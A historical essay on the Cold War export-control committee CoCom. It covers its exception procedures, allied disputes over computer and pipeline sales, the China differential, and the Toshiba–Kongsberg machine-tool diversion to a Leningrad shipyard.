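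A single member could also veto an exception. Britain wanted to sell two computers made by its national champion, ICL, to a physics institute at Serpukhov in the Soviet Union, in a deal worth more than £5 million. The United States vetoed the sale in 1970, citing the machines' American components. Prime Minister Edward Heath appealed to President Nixon in person, and in July 1971 he told the House of Commons that the Americans had withdrawn their objection (Hansard 1971). He said the contract would ensure that the institute used the computers only for peaceful purposes. *Swimming with the coelacanth* reports that, in return for lifting the veto, the Americans expected Britain to support "tight controls" on computers in the next list review.

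In 1972, against the advice of the Defense and Commerce Departments, Nixon dropped American objections to allied sales to Poland of technology for making integrated circuits. He hoped that Britain would keep opposing such sales to other communist countries. An editorial note to Nixon's *Message From President Nixon to British Prime Minister Heath* quotes an aide as saying that Heath had not responded to this hope.

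### Three routes for a sale

Members used three procedures to approve sales of listed items. Under national discretion, the exporting government decided alone and reported the sale afterwards. Other sales went to CoCom for a short review in which members were inclined to approve. The most sensitive sales needed a full exception, which required every member's consent.

How a computer export was approved depended largely on the machine's processing data rate, a measure of how fast the central processor handled data. Mann (1985), in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, explains the limits that took effect in January 1985. Governments could license low-level machines of 5 to 15 million bits per second at their own discretion, reporting monthly to CoCom. Mainframes of 28 to 48 million bits per second went through a 30-day review, with a presumption in favour of the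 sale if the buyer was acceptable. Above 48 million, any of the 15 members could veto the sale.

The short review made delay less useful as a way to block a sale. An American plan from the previous decade shows how it could work. The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) set out what the United States would seek in that year's review of computer controls. It raised the ceiling for the easier procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. CoCom would approve sales below the new ceiling automatically after 28 days, subject to three conditions:

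- The exporting government had to assure CoCom that the buyer and the intended use met the requirements.
- The buyer had to sign a statement promising peaceful use, access to the computer and reports of any significant change.
- The seller had to visit the computer every month, or every three months for less powerful machines, and report on its use.

The boundaries between the routes were less firm than one would infer from the numbers. In 1985 Commerce Department officials told Mann they were unsure whether an objection during the 30-day review amounted to a veto. One of them, William Archey, added that CoCom's rules barred sales to military users even at national discretion, and that the United States would therefore keep raising such objections.

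### A computer for Chinese oil exploration

A firm seeking an exception first applied to its government. For multinational companies, it was not always clear which government that was. In July 1978 the United States asked CoCom to approve the sale of an IBM computer to a factory in Shenyang. Japan replied that the main parts came from outside the United States and that IBM Japan had assembled them, so Japan should make the request. West Germany supported Japan, having had similar disputes over IBM's German subsidiary. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted its own, and CoCom approved it.

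The sale of a Cyber 172 to China, which Gong reconstructs, was more difficult. The Cyber 172 was a large computer made by the American company Control Data. In 1974 the company's French subsidiary, working with a French oil firm, agreed to sell one to a Chinese state trading company for $6.7 million. The computer would process seismic data from offshore oil exploration. Control Data's Canadian subsidiary had tried to sell China the same product but lost the sale.

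France put the case to CoCom, but the seller also needed a licence from the US Commerce Department. The French subsidiary applied for one through its American parent in May 1975.

Washington had an elaborate procedure for judging other members' exception requests. The State Department passed them to a working group of officials from State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA as an adviser. If the group could not agree, the request went up to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries. Officials considered the equipment's specifications, the buyer, the proposed use and whether the buyer could get something similar outside CoCom. Officials in Washington therefore had to agree to an ally's request before it could get unanimous consent in Paris.

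CoCom's rules called for an answer to a request within 18 days. If none came, the request returned to the agenda two weeks later, and after that the requesting government could grant extensions a week at a time. The U.S. Commerce Department took 17 months to approve the Cyber 172 computer.

The main obstacle to selling China the Cyber 172 computer was safeguards, the conditions meant to keep a civilian computer from doing military work. China would not accept on-site inspections. In September 1975 the American government rejected the sale of another computer to China, the Burroughs B-7700, as too sophisticated. The Cyber 172 was about as advanced, but it had only one declared use, while the B-7700 had a wide range of possible uses. American officials were therefore more flexible about the Cyber 172 and accepted a letter from the Chinese buyer in place of the formal statement they required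 from Soviet buyers.

In March 1976 the Commerce Department set conditions that were harsher than Control Data had expected, including limits on use at the seismic data centre for at least three years. In May the company came up with a compromise in which it would station a technician at the site for 18 months, with the possibility of later visits. The Chinese accepted in principle but would not give the technician unrestricted access. On 20 October the department approved the sale, and the American delegate in Paris withdrew the objection to France's request. The computer reached China in September 1979, five years after the contract.

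Safeguards for Soviet sales were stricter on paper. In 1975 an American company was licensed to sell a computer system to the Kama River truck plant. A task force led by the Defense Department wanted company staff on site for four or five years, and reports on how the plant used computer time. The company feared that the Soviets would accuse its employees of espionage. The task force then agreed that a plant representative could send the reports to the American embassy if the company countersigned them. The Department of Defense's *INTOURIST Reservation System* (1975) comes from a similar study of safeguards for a computer system that IBM wanted to sell to the Soviet travel agency.

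It is hard to know how well such conditions worked. GAO could not determine whether all the Kama River safeguards were in the final licence, because the Commerce Department could not find the document. An American official told the Office of Technology Assessment that "it makes us feel good" to receive signed promises about end use, though they might have limited effect.

### Who asked and who refused

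CoCom approved most of the requests it received. The figures below, which Cupitt and McIntyre compiled, cover the middle of the 1970s.

| Year | All requests | American requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

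The United States made about two-fifths of the requests for exceptions, and none of the 101 requests that CoCom refused was American. In 1977, the United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that CoCom refused.

Not every unsuccessful request was refused, because governments could withdraw one that was going badly. In 1976 they withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved, and only about $1 million of the withdrawn total was American. Some large projects also ended without a clear decision. In January 1975 the United States and Britain objected to West Germany's plan to build a $600 million nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad. West Germany abandoned the project the next year, officially because of a disagreement with Moscow over supplying electricity to West Berlin. German officials later disagreed about whether CoCom had ever approved the plant.

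American requests could also fail because another member objected. In 1978 the United States wanted to sell a laser with welding equipment to the Zil car plant in the Soviet Union. Another member, which GAO does not name, objected because Washington had recently opposed that member's request to sell the same type of equipment to the same plant. The United States withdrew its request, but the following year it licensed the laser without the welding accessories. The accessories could be exported to the bloc without a licence, and GAO thought it conceivable that the plant had ended up with both.

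### Why the United States asked so often and objected so often

Computers dominated the exceptions, and the value of the computer sales that CoCom approved rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977. The United States requested many exceptions because it led the world in computers, and an American company was the preferred or only supplier of many of these machines.

American officials took a broader view of what was strategic, so they objected often. They also disagreed among themselves. Johnson (1973), in *Study of the COCOM System*, reported to Nixon that every agency considered the system effective. But the State and Commerce Departments wanted to cut the list to the minimum that security required. The Defense Department opposed another sharp reduction and argued that earlier ones had not satisfied the allies. It blamed many of CoCom's difficulties on these divisions in Washington.

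The allies complained about the delays and the double standard. GAO's *Export Controls* found that they were disturbed by slow American decisions and by what they considered an inflexible position on what to control. GAO also examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States held up more of them, and for longer, than other members did. The American delegation in Paris often could not explain the delay, and some officials in Washington did not know that CoCom had deadlines.

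Many Europeans suspected that the real motive was commercial. French officials said members blocked sales of products they could not yet make themselves and changed their minds once they could. British electronics firms thought American companies wanted goods kept on the list until they were ready to sell to Eastern Europe.

The evidence that the United States deliberately used CoCom for commercial advantage is mixed. CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to the processing of most American export cases, so the delays hurt American exporters too. In July 1978 President Carter stopped Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, then reversed the decision nine months later. Some Europeans saw this as a way to keep competitors out, but a French company won the contract. By 1979 Europeans were increasingly inclined to blame the complexity of the American system.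 The laser case better supports the charge of a double standard, since the United States had sought approval for a sale it had just denied to an ally.

### The reforms of the 1980s

The Reagan administration wanted faster decisions on list changes and more military advice. By the mid-1980s, CoCom was reviewing part of its list each year instead of the whole list every few years. It had also set up a group of military experts to advise on the strategic importance of particular technologies, but it kept the unanimity rule. The Pentagon had wanted allied defence ministries to play a larger part since at least 1973. According to Johnson, the State Department thought at that time that the United States could not properly influence how other governments divided the work.

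In the summer of 1984, members agreed to ease controls on mainframes and personal computers but tighten them on software and superminicomputers, a class of powerful smaller machines. The new rules relied more on verbal definitions, which were harder to apply than numerical limits. For example, they freed some "embedded" computers, those built into other equipment. A Commerce Department official told Mann that under one reading this would free almost nothing, because industry did not build products that way. The department planned to study the monthly shipping reports for signs that allies were reading the rules more generously.

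American officials disagreed about what they had negotiated. The Defense Department told reporters that 48 million bits per second was a "red line" above which CoCom would effectively ban sales. Commerce Department officials said the other members had explicitly rejected a red line, though they conceded that sales above that level would face much closer scrutiny.

Technical leadership also gave some members more influence than the formal rules did. By the early 1990s, the United States and Japan were negotiating the rules for supercomputers between themselves and only consulting Britain and other European countries.

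### Whether unanimity made CoCom weak

CoCom's unanimity rule let the least willing member set the policy on new controls, as the American failure over ball-bearing machinery shows. This is a common objection to unanimity, but for goods already on the list, the strictest member usually prevailed. A majority vote might have overridden many of the American objections and shortened the list faster.

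Unanimity also suited a committee whose decisions had no legal force. An outvoted government would have had little reason to comply, but under unanimity every government had agreed to the common list. A member could still claim a "national interest exception" and go ahead with a sale that CoCom had refused. CoCom received more than a thousand requests a year, but a State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that members had used this exception only about 12 times in 30 years.

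But that count leaves out sales that never came before the committee. Governments sometimes decided they did not need to submit a case, or settled it privately at a high level, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. France let its computer company CII go ahead with a project in Romania without CoCom's approval. One French official said CoCom did not matter when a country's real interests were at stake.

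Britain's dispute over ICL shows why governments usually stayed within the rules. In 1969 Harold Wilson's government was prepared to consider exporting the company's computers even if Washington refused to license them. But British officials wanted to keep CoCom because they feared their competitors would sell whatever they liked without it. They could accept limits on British firms more easily if French and Japanese firms faced the same ones. ICL also depended on American components, so Britain had a strong reason to avoid a confrontation whatever CoCom's voting rule was.

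## What kept the allies together: shared interest or American pressure

Britain stayed within CoCom's rules during the ICL dispute partly out of shared interest and partly because of American pressure. Historians disagree about which did more to hold the allies together.

### Explanations for allied cooperation

The oldest explanation is coercion. In *Western Economic Warfare* (1968), the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson argued that Western Europe gave in to American demands because it depended on the United States for its defence. Milward (2002), reviewing *The Economic Cold War*, calls Adler-Karlsson's book the first attempt at a comprehensive study of the subject. Cain's *Economic Statecraft during the Cold War* puts more weight on money, arguing that European countries had to impose similar bans to keep their Marshall aid. Eloranta and Ojala (2005), in *East-West Trade and the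 Cold War*, contrast this older view with the work of Alan Dobson, Ian Jackson and Tor Egil Førland, who found that American coercion was less successful than earlier writers had thought and that Britain and France in particular moderated the controls.

Lind and Mastanduno emphasize a second explanation, fear of the Soviet Union. Fear gave the allies a reason to control exports, but it did not determine how much they should control. In both world wars, governments ended up banning almost all trade with the enemy. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, argues that if Western governments really thought Moscow was determined to expand, the logical policy was to cut off trade with Eastern Europe. West European governments did not do so, probably because they feared the political and economic consequences.

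Fear of the Soviet Union could also make a government more cautious about controls. Norway, Denmark and Belgium felt exposed to a Soviet attack, and Germany had overrun all three a few years earlier. According to Mastanduno's *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), this made them especially wary of the risks of economic warfare.

Other writers stress that Western Europe wanted a short list of controlled goods because it needed the trade. American officials accepted this up to a point. In 1948 they estimated that Western Europe would have to import $5–6 billion worth from Eastern Europe during the Marshall Plan, and export about as much. There was also a military argument for a short list. In Eloranta and Ojala's book, Dobson points out that weapons can be used at once, while industrial goods take time to add to a country's military strength, and a nuclear war might end before they could.

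The political scientists Michael Mastanduno and Lisa Martin focus on what the leading country does. Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment*, attributes much of CoCom's success or failure to the quality of American leadership, including whether Washington kept its demands within limits the allies could accept. Martin (1992), in *Coercive Cooperation*, tested her theory on 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 and on four detailed case studies, two of them on the Soviet Union. She found that governments often join sanctions because another government has persuaded them with threats and promises. Such threats and promises work best when they are credible, and a leading country gains credibility by accepting heavy costs itself and by working through an international institution.

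### When a supplier gains by selling

A small example shows how these explanations fit together. It is illustrative, and the numbers do not describe any real case.

Two allied countries, A and B, both make a machine that a rival wants. If only one sells, it earns 6. If both sell, they share the market and earn 3 each. Whether one or both sell, the rival becomes more dangerous and each ally loses 4 in security. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

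| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A sells | 2, −4 | −1, −1 |

Each country does better by selling, whatever the other does. If B withholds, A gets 2 by selling and 0 by withholding. If B sells, the rival has the machine anyway, and A gets −1 by selling and −4 by withholding. Both therefore sell and get −1 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both withheld.

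Suppose the allies now fear the rival more, and the security loss rises from 4 to 7. A country that sells alone gets −1, so it prefers to withhold as long as its ally does too. But if the ally sells, the country still does better by selling (−4) than by withholding (−7). Greater fear makes cooperation possible, but each country needs to know that the other is also withholding. CoCom's meetings and its reports on sales helped provide that assurance.

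A penalty can also change the choice. Suppose the security loss is 4 again, and a country that sells loses aid worth 4. Selling alone now brings −2 and selling alongside the other country brings −5, so withholding is better whatever the other country does. A side payment of 4 to a country that withholds has the same effect.

The leading country has to pay for a promise when it works, while a threat hurts the leader when it fails and has to be carried out. If the threat is to cut off aid that pays for an ally's army, carrying it out would weaken the whole alliance, and the ally may guess that the leader will not do it.

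The countries also face this choice repeatedly. If A's sale ends the cooperation, A gains 2 now but loses 1 in every later round, because both countries then sell. If A values later rounds as much as the present one, the losses cancel the gain after two more rounds.

### The Battle Act of 1951

In early 1950, officials in the Commerce and Defense Departments were frustrated with the allies' reluctance in CoCom and suggested using coercion if high-level talks failed. According to Mastanduno, the State Department opposed this, and its view became American policy. Congress was less patient, and in October 1951 it passed the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, usually known as the Battle Act after its sponsor, Representative Laurie Battle.

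The act, *Public Law 213* (U.S. Congress, 1951), required an official called the Administrator to decide within 30 days which goods the allies should embargo, including arms, atomic energy materials, petroleum, and goods important for making weapons. Countries receiving American aid had 60 days to adjust. If a country knowingly let such goods go to the Soviet bloc after that, the United States had to end all military, economic and financial aid to that country once the Administrator recommended it. For less important goods, the United States would end aid if the president found that the country was not cooperating effectively, or was not giving Washington enough information to judge whether it was.

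A large exception let the president continue the aid if ending it would clearly harm American security, unless the shipment contained arms or atomic energy materials. The president had to consider the country's contribution to common defence, the value of the aid to the United States, the importance of what the country bought from the Soviet bloc, and the quality of its export controls. Each exception went to six congressional committees, and the president had to review it every quarter. Senators Kem, Wherry and Malone had wanted a law that left the president no discretion. Senator John Sparkman of the Foreign Relations Committee helped persuade the Senate to accept the milder bill.

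No CoCom member lost its aid under the Battle Act. In 1952, for example, Denmark delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union under an earlier agreement, and President Truman let its aid continue.

The absence of aid cuts does not prove that the act had no effect, because a successful threat does not have to be carried out. The exceptions are better evidence, since governments shipped listed goods and kept their aid. The timing also suggests that the act was not the main reason for the long embargo list of the early 1950s. The list had reached 270 items by November 1951, and the new penalty could not apply until late December at the earliest. But earlier aid laws contained similar threats, and European governments knew what Congress was debating, so American pressure probably played some part.

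The Korean War explains more of the allies' cooperation. Before the war, American officials had made little progress in persuading the allies to put rearmament ahead of economic recovery. The North Korean attack made West Europeans fear that Moscow might use force against them too, though Mastanduno notes that this fear may not have been well founded. In September 1950, less than three months after the war began, the American, British and French foreign ministers reached a common position on export controls.

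When fear eased after the Korean armistice, the allies bargained. Winston Churchill, again Britain's prime minister, pushed for a much shorter list. American officials could have kept the old controls on their own, but European firms would then have been free to sell the Soviet bloc many goods that American firms could not. To keep American goods from reaching the bloc through Europe, Washington might also have had to restrict exports to its allies, which officials were anxious to avoid. Before the 1954 review, the United States controlled 474 items that were on CoCom's lists and another 113 on its own. The review left 252 items on CoCom's lists, and Washington cut its own list to a similar length. In a tacit exchange, the other members agreed to enforce the remaining controls better.

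The United States had largely stopped giving economic aid to Western Europe by the end of the 1950s, but CoCom lasted until 1994. The threat to withdraw aid therefore cannot explain why the allies stayed together for most of that time.

### Britain and the China differential

The China Committee, known as CHINCOM, managed CoCom's stricter controls on China, which officials called the China differential. The allies had a strong reason to accept these controls at first, because Chinese troops were fighting soldiers from several member countries in Korea. In May 1951 the United Nations General Assembly also called for an embargo on arms and strategic materials to China.

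That reason weakened after the Korean armistice in 1953. The 1954 review then widened the differential by cutting the Soviet list but not the Chinese one. Western firms could now sell many goods to Moscow that they could not sell to Beijing, even though the Soviets could pass them on to China. In August 1955, a French Foreign Ministry official called the gap ineffective and told an American diplomat that France wanted to remove it, according to a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. By December, the National Security Council was discussing a British decision to reduce the controls unilaterally.

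For a while, the allies used CHINCOM's two exceptions procedures to loosen the controls without openly breaking with Washington. One required consultation before a sale, and the other required only a notice afterwards. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, Kalijarvi (1957) reported that exceptions for embargoed goods had risen from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. He warned that the dispute threatened to divide the United States from Britain and France, and recommended seeking a compromise.

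Washington made some concessions to the allies. In April 1957 the newspaper report *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban* described it as bowing to British and Japanese pressure. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) describes the talks that followed. On 7 May, France proposed ending the differential within six months to a year. The United States offered to free many items if members tightened the controls on the rest. On 21 May a small group of other delegations proposed a compromise, which the United States and a majority of members supported two days later. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it, and Japan and Canada reserved their positions.

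Britain was losing patience. A British minister, Allan Noble, told the Commons that the government was "not going to fritter about with this problem", according to the newspaper report *Trade With China*. On 30 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, announced that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. He told the House that most other member countries would probably follow, and MPs complained that the decision had taken three years (Hansard, 1957). The other countries did follow, though the United States kept its total embargo on trade with China.

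In the earlier example, Britain had little to lose by selling to China. American firms were already out of the Chinese market. The CIA thought ending the differential would not greatly help China get goods it could not already obtain by transshipment. China would save about $35 million a year, mostly on transport and on the high prices it paid for smuggled or uncontrolled goods, when its total trade with non-communist countries was almost $1 billion a year. Like the United States, China could reward or penalize the allies. The CIA thought it was withholding coal and iron ore from Japan to make Japan drop the controls.

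The United States did not punish Britain. On 5 June, President Eisenhower told reporters that there was not much advantage in keeping the differential, according to an editor's note to the *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* (1957), though he did not call for ending it completely. The American government was unsure that the policy was worth a serious quarrel, so any threat to defend it was hard to believe.

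### The shorter list of 1958

Britain next turned to the Soviet list. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 353d Meeting of the National Security Council*, the council heard in January 1958 that London would propose dropping 43 percent of the items on the embargo list, apart from munitions and atomic energy goods, and would want further justification for another 34 items. London also wanted to abolish the quantitative and surveillance lists. American officials had to decide whether keeping controls they considered effective mattered more than keeping the allies united.

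The allies compromised again in July, when the Consultative Group agreed to a large reduction in the embargo list, which took effect on 15 August. A British minister told the Commons that the government had substantially achieved its aim of limiting the list to goods "of real strategic significance" (Hansard, 1958). But Britain did not get everything it wanted, because a surveillance list survived.

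The shorter list was easier to maintain. At a later review of about 120 items, members removed five from the embargo list and added five that the United States had proposed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. They could not agree on five electronics items, including radio transmitters and radar equipment that mattered to Britain. Members argued over particular products like these for years, but no longer over whether the whole embargo made sense.

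The European preference for a short list best explains these years. That explanation also fits Mastanduno's account of leadership, since Washington gave up much of the broad economic embargo it had wanted in 1950 and kept allied support for controls on goods with a clearer military use.

### No exceptions after Afghanistan

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 gave the United States a new reason to tighten controls. In January 1980 President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and suspended licences for high-technology exports. His administration also asked CoCom's members to stop approving exceptions for the Soviet Union, a policy that became known as "no exceptions" and lasted until 1989.

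The allies' compliance is weak evidence that they shared the American view. Under the unanimity rule, the United States could block a sale by objecting to it, and the allies complied by not going ahead anyway.

The allies were less helpful where the United States had no veto. Armco, an American steelmaker, had agreed with a Japanese partner to build a plant for electrical steel at Novolipetsk in the Soviet Union. After Washington blocked the American part of the deal, the French company Creusot-Loire took the contract. Carter's policy worked best on goods that CoCom already controlled. Shared alarm about Afghanistan made it easier for the allies to tolerate stricter use of existing rules, but did not persuade them to give up ordinary industrial trade.

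### The Siberian gas pipeline

The most serious dispute was about a pipeline to carry natural gas from western Siberia to Western Europe. European firms would supply pipe, turbines and compressors, European banks would lend much of the money, and the Soviet Union would repay the loans from gas sales. After the oil price shocks of the 1970s, West European governments wanted an alternative to Middle Eastern oil, and they wanted orders for industries that were losing jobs. The Reagan administration objected that the pipeline would earn Moscow hard currency and make Western Europe depend on Soviet energy.

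This dispute fell largely outside CoCom, because most of the equipment was not on the Industrial List and CoCom had no authority over gas purchases or ordinary bank loans. As with the steel pipe of 1962, Washington had to act outside CoCom. This time it used American law and justified the sanctions as foreign policy measures.

American law gave Washington some control over goods after they left the country. Under a re-export control, a foreign buyer needs an American licence before sending American goods on to another country. The United States used such controls throughout the Cold War, including on the American components in ICL's computers. Allies disliked them because they gave American officials a say over trade between other countries. An extraterritorial control can go further and cover goods made abroad or firms that operate there.

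After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. This stopped General Electric from shipping parts for turbines that European firms were building. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign companies making equipment under American licences. The new rules applied to existing contracts, so a French factory could break American law by delivering French-made equipment it had already promised.

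The allies were furious about the American ban. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, usually close to Reagan, said "We have been deeply wounded by a friend" and complained that the ban was causing layoffs in Britain. The French foreign minister said it might become the "beginning of the end of the Atlantic Alliance". Lind and Mastanduno write that European governments said the ban violated international law and told their firms to fulfil their contracts. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, to ship its compressors. Britain used its 1980 Protection of Trading Interests Act to forbid several firms from obeying the ban.

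The Commerce Department responded by restricting some of these firms' access to American goods and technology. Such a penalty can persuade a company acting alone to give up a contract, but it was much less effective when the company's own government had ordered it to go ahead and was willing to defend it.

Martin's theory helps explain why the pressure failed. No institution backed the United States, since the allies had never agreed to treat the pipeline as a CoCom matter. The United States also looked unwilling to bear heavy costs. In 1981 Reagan had lifted Carter's restrictions on grain sales, a decision that Dobson, in Eloranta and Ojala's book, attributes to the political power of American farmers. American equipment makers did lose orders because of the pipeline sanctions, but Europeans could still point out that Washington was selling wheat to Moscow while asking them to give up gas.

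Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November 1982. He announced that in return the allies would study their energy needs, sign no new contracts for Soviet gas during the study, strengthen CoCom's controls on strategic goods, and work towards common terms for export credits. France immediately denied being party to any such agreement. The settlement let Washington back down with some promises from its allies, but it did not stop the pipeline. Lind and Mastanduno quote a judgment that the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

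American pressure was more successful in the 1980s when it concerned goods that the allies already considered strategic. Software and superminicomputers were among these goods, and CoCom tightened controls on them less than two years after the pipeline settlement.

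## The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale and the problem of enforcement

CoCom's members agreed on a list of goods to keep from the Soviet Union, but the committee had no inspectors and could not fine companies or penalize members. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) puts the committee's permanent staff at about a dozen and its annual budget at roughly $500,000. The best-known breach, which became public in 1987, was the sale of Japanese machine tools and Norwegian computer controls to a shipyard in Leningrad.

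### Unequal enforcement

In the 1980s the United States employed about 620 officials to license exports, inspect shipments and investigate violations. Norway had six people in its licensing office. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), whose main job was to promote exports, had about 40 licensing staff. It received some 200,000 applications a year, or roughly 20 per person every working day.

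The ministry's legal authority to restrict exports was also weak. In 1969 the organisers of a Japanese trade exhibition in China applied to export nearly 3,000 items, and MITI refused 19 of them because of CoCom's rules. The Tokyo District Court held that the refusal was illegal because Japanese law allowed export restrictions only for economic reasons. According to a study of Japan's controls published by the National Academies, MITI did not change its practice after the ruling, and exporters rarely challenged it. The system relied on companies to fill in their applications truthfully.

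Governments themselves could also evade the rules. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then relented because a French supplier offered similar machines. The French had exported theirs without asking CoCom. France never admitted the sales, so the American company could not get the CoCom exception it needed. Wrubel writes that the United States had tended to overlook such evasions because it feared that pressuring its allies might break up CoCom.

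When CoCom's members called for more equal national controls in 1982, Toshiba Machine was already building the machines for Leningrad.

### Eight machines for a Leningrad shipyard

In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB, wanted to buy machines for making large ship propellers. It contacted Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, which was 50.8 percent owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. The Soviets chose the MBP-110. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each machine stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across.

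A machine tool's axes are the directions in which it can move or turn the cutting tool or the workpiece. The MBP-110 controlled nine axes at once. CoCom barred the sale to the Soviet bloc of milling machines with more than two axes.

The buyers wanted numerical controllers, the computers that direct the cutting, from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer. Kongsberg's NC-2000 controller suited the scheme, according to a 1987 press article in *Soviet Trade*, a folder of Reagan White House papers at the Reagan Library. Manufacturers often used the NC-2000 with simple two-axis machines, so Kongsberg could export it legally, but a technician could convert it to nine axes with a few wiring changes that were almost impossible to detect.

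The parties signed the main contract in Moscow on 24 April 1981, at the office of C. Itoh, Toshiba Machine's usual export broker. The contract described two-axis machines, and a secret protocol provided for the upgrade. Less than a month later, Toshiba Machine asked MITI for permission to export a two-axis model called the TDP 70/110, supposedly for an electric power utility in Leningrad. The company's sales brochures listed no such model, but MITI approved the export. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports that a MITI official had written a memo on how the company could get around CoCom's rules. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controller was for less advanced machinery.

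The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* describes the deliveries, drawing on an investigation that Toshiba Corporation commissioned from two law firms. Toshiba Machine shipped the four large machines in 1983, for about $17 million, and Kongsberg's employees restored their full capabilities in Leningrad. In 1984, without Kongsberg's help, Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four smaller, five-axis machines for $10.7 million, this time calling them drilling machines. Wako Koeki knew about the deception, but C. Itoh apparently did not.

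CoCom's import certificates, introduced in 1951, were no use here because they were meant to catch exporters who lied about where goods were going. Toshiba Machine openly named Leningrad as the destination but lied about what it was shipping. Someone with technical training would have had to look at the machines to detect the lie, but Japanese customs officers passed the first shipment without opening the crates.

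### A letter and four denials

Hitori Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office, left the firm in December 1985 and sent a detailed account of the sale to CoCom's chairman, Ranieri Tallarigo. Kumagai was in a dispute with his employer and said he felt remorse about the sale. Tallarigo had no investigators, so he showed the letter to Japan's delegate. MITI asked Toshiba Machine about the charges, and the company denied them. In March 1986 the delegate assured Tallarigo that the charges were unfounded.

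Kumagai's details fitted what the Pentagon had already found while following signs of a wide Soviet search for submarine technology. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's in-house journal by an officer who worked on the affair, gives a chronology of what followed. Japan denied the allegations when Washington raised them in 1986. That December Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defense, took fuller evidence to Tokyo, but the Japanese government rejected it, relying on information from Toshiba. In January 1987 the Americans presented the case at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway opened a police investigation the following month, and Japan again denied the allegations.

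Publicity prompted the official action that private approaches had not. The *Washington Times* ran the story on 20 March 1987. Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone, who was about to visit Washington, received a full briefing on 10 April and ordered an investigation. On 30 April, 16 months after Kumagai's letter, police raided Toshiba Machine. By then its employees had destroyed documents, and the company had sent MITI a second set of false statements.

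### Why precise milling makes a propeller quieter

A propeller makes two distinctive sounds. The first comes from cavitation. As a blade moves through the water, the pressure on one of its faces drops. If it drops far enough, the water there forms bubbles of vapour, which collapse noisily. Bumps and errors in the blade's shape lower the pressure further at particular points, so a submarine with smoother, more accurately shaped blades can go faster before this noise starts.

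The other sound is a set of steady tones. The hull and fins leave patches of slower water in their wake, and each blade passes through these patches once per turn. A propeller with seven blades, turning once a second, produces seven pulses a second, and sonar operators can pick out this regular signal from the random noise of the sea. Designers weaken the pulses by curving and twisting the blades so that each blade enters the slower water gradually.

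Twisted blades are hard to make. A two-axis machine cannot hold its cutter at the right angle to a surface that curves in several directions, so workers have to finish the blades by hand, and no two come out quite alike. A machine with more axes can follow the whole surface and cut every blade to the same shape.

### How much harm the machines did

American estimates of the damage were very large. A Pentagon official said that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion over the next 15 to 20 years to make up for it. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO had once been able to hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and could now hear them from only 10. King's College London found claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range so wide that nobody can have had a reliable figure. High estimates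 were also useful to the Pentagon. According to *The Toshiba Case*, many Defense Department officials used and leaked the intelligence to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines.

The main difficulty with these claims is that Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. The Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, had improved mountings that kept turbine noise from reaching the water. The National Interest's *The Victor III Class Submarine* attributes the design partly to information from the spy ring of John Walker, who sold US Navy secrets to Moscow for nearly 18 years and pleaded guilty in 1985. Walker's material showed the Soviets how easily the Americans could track their submarines by sound. That gave them a reason to order the milling machines, but also to reduce noise in every other way they could.

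American officials also changed their minds about which machines the Soviets used to make submarine propellers. They first believed it was the nine-axis models, but later thought it was the five-axis models and that the larger ones made propellers for aircraft carriers. The five-axis machines were not running until late 1984, so they cannot be the reason submarines were already harder to follow in the early 1980s. Nor can they account for the design of the quiet Akula class, whose first boat entered service in 1984.

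The machines could still have improved the propellers the Soviets made afterwards, since a navy can fit a new propeller to an old submarine. By one estimate, each of the large machines could produce 12 to 17 propellers a year. In April 1987 five Victor III submarines took up positions off the American coast, as others had before, and the US Navy found them much harder to track. But the Soviets were also quietening pumps, gears and other machinery, and no public evidence separates the effect of the propellers from the effect of these other changes.

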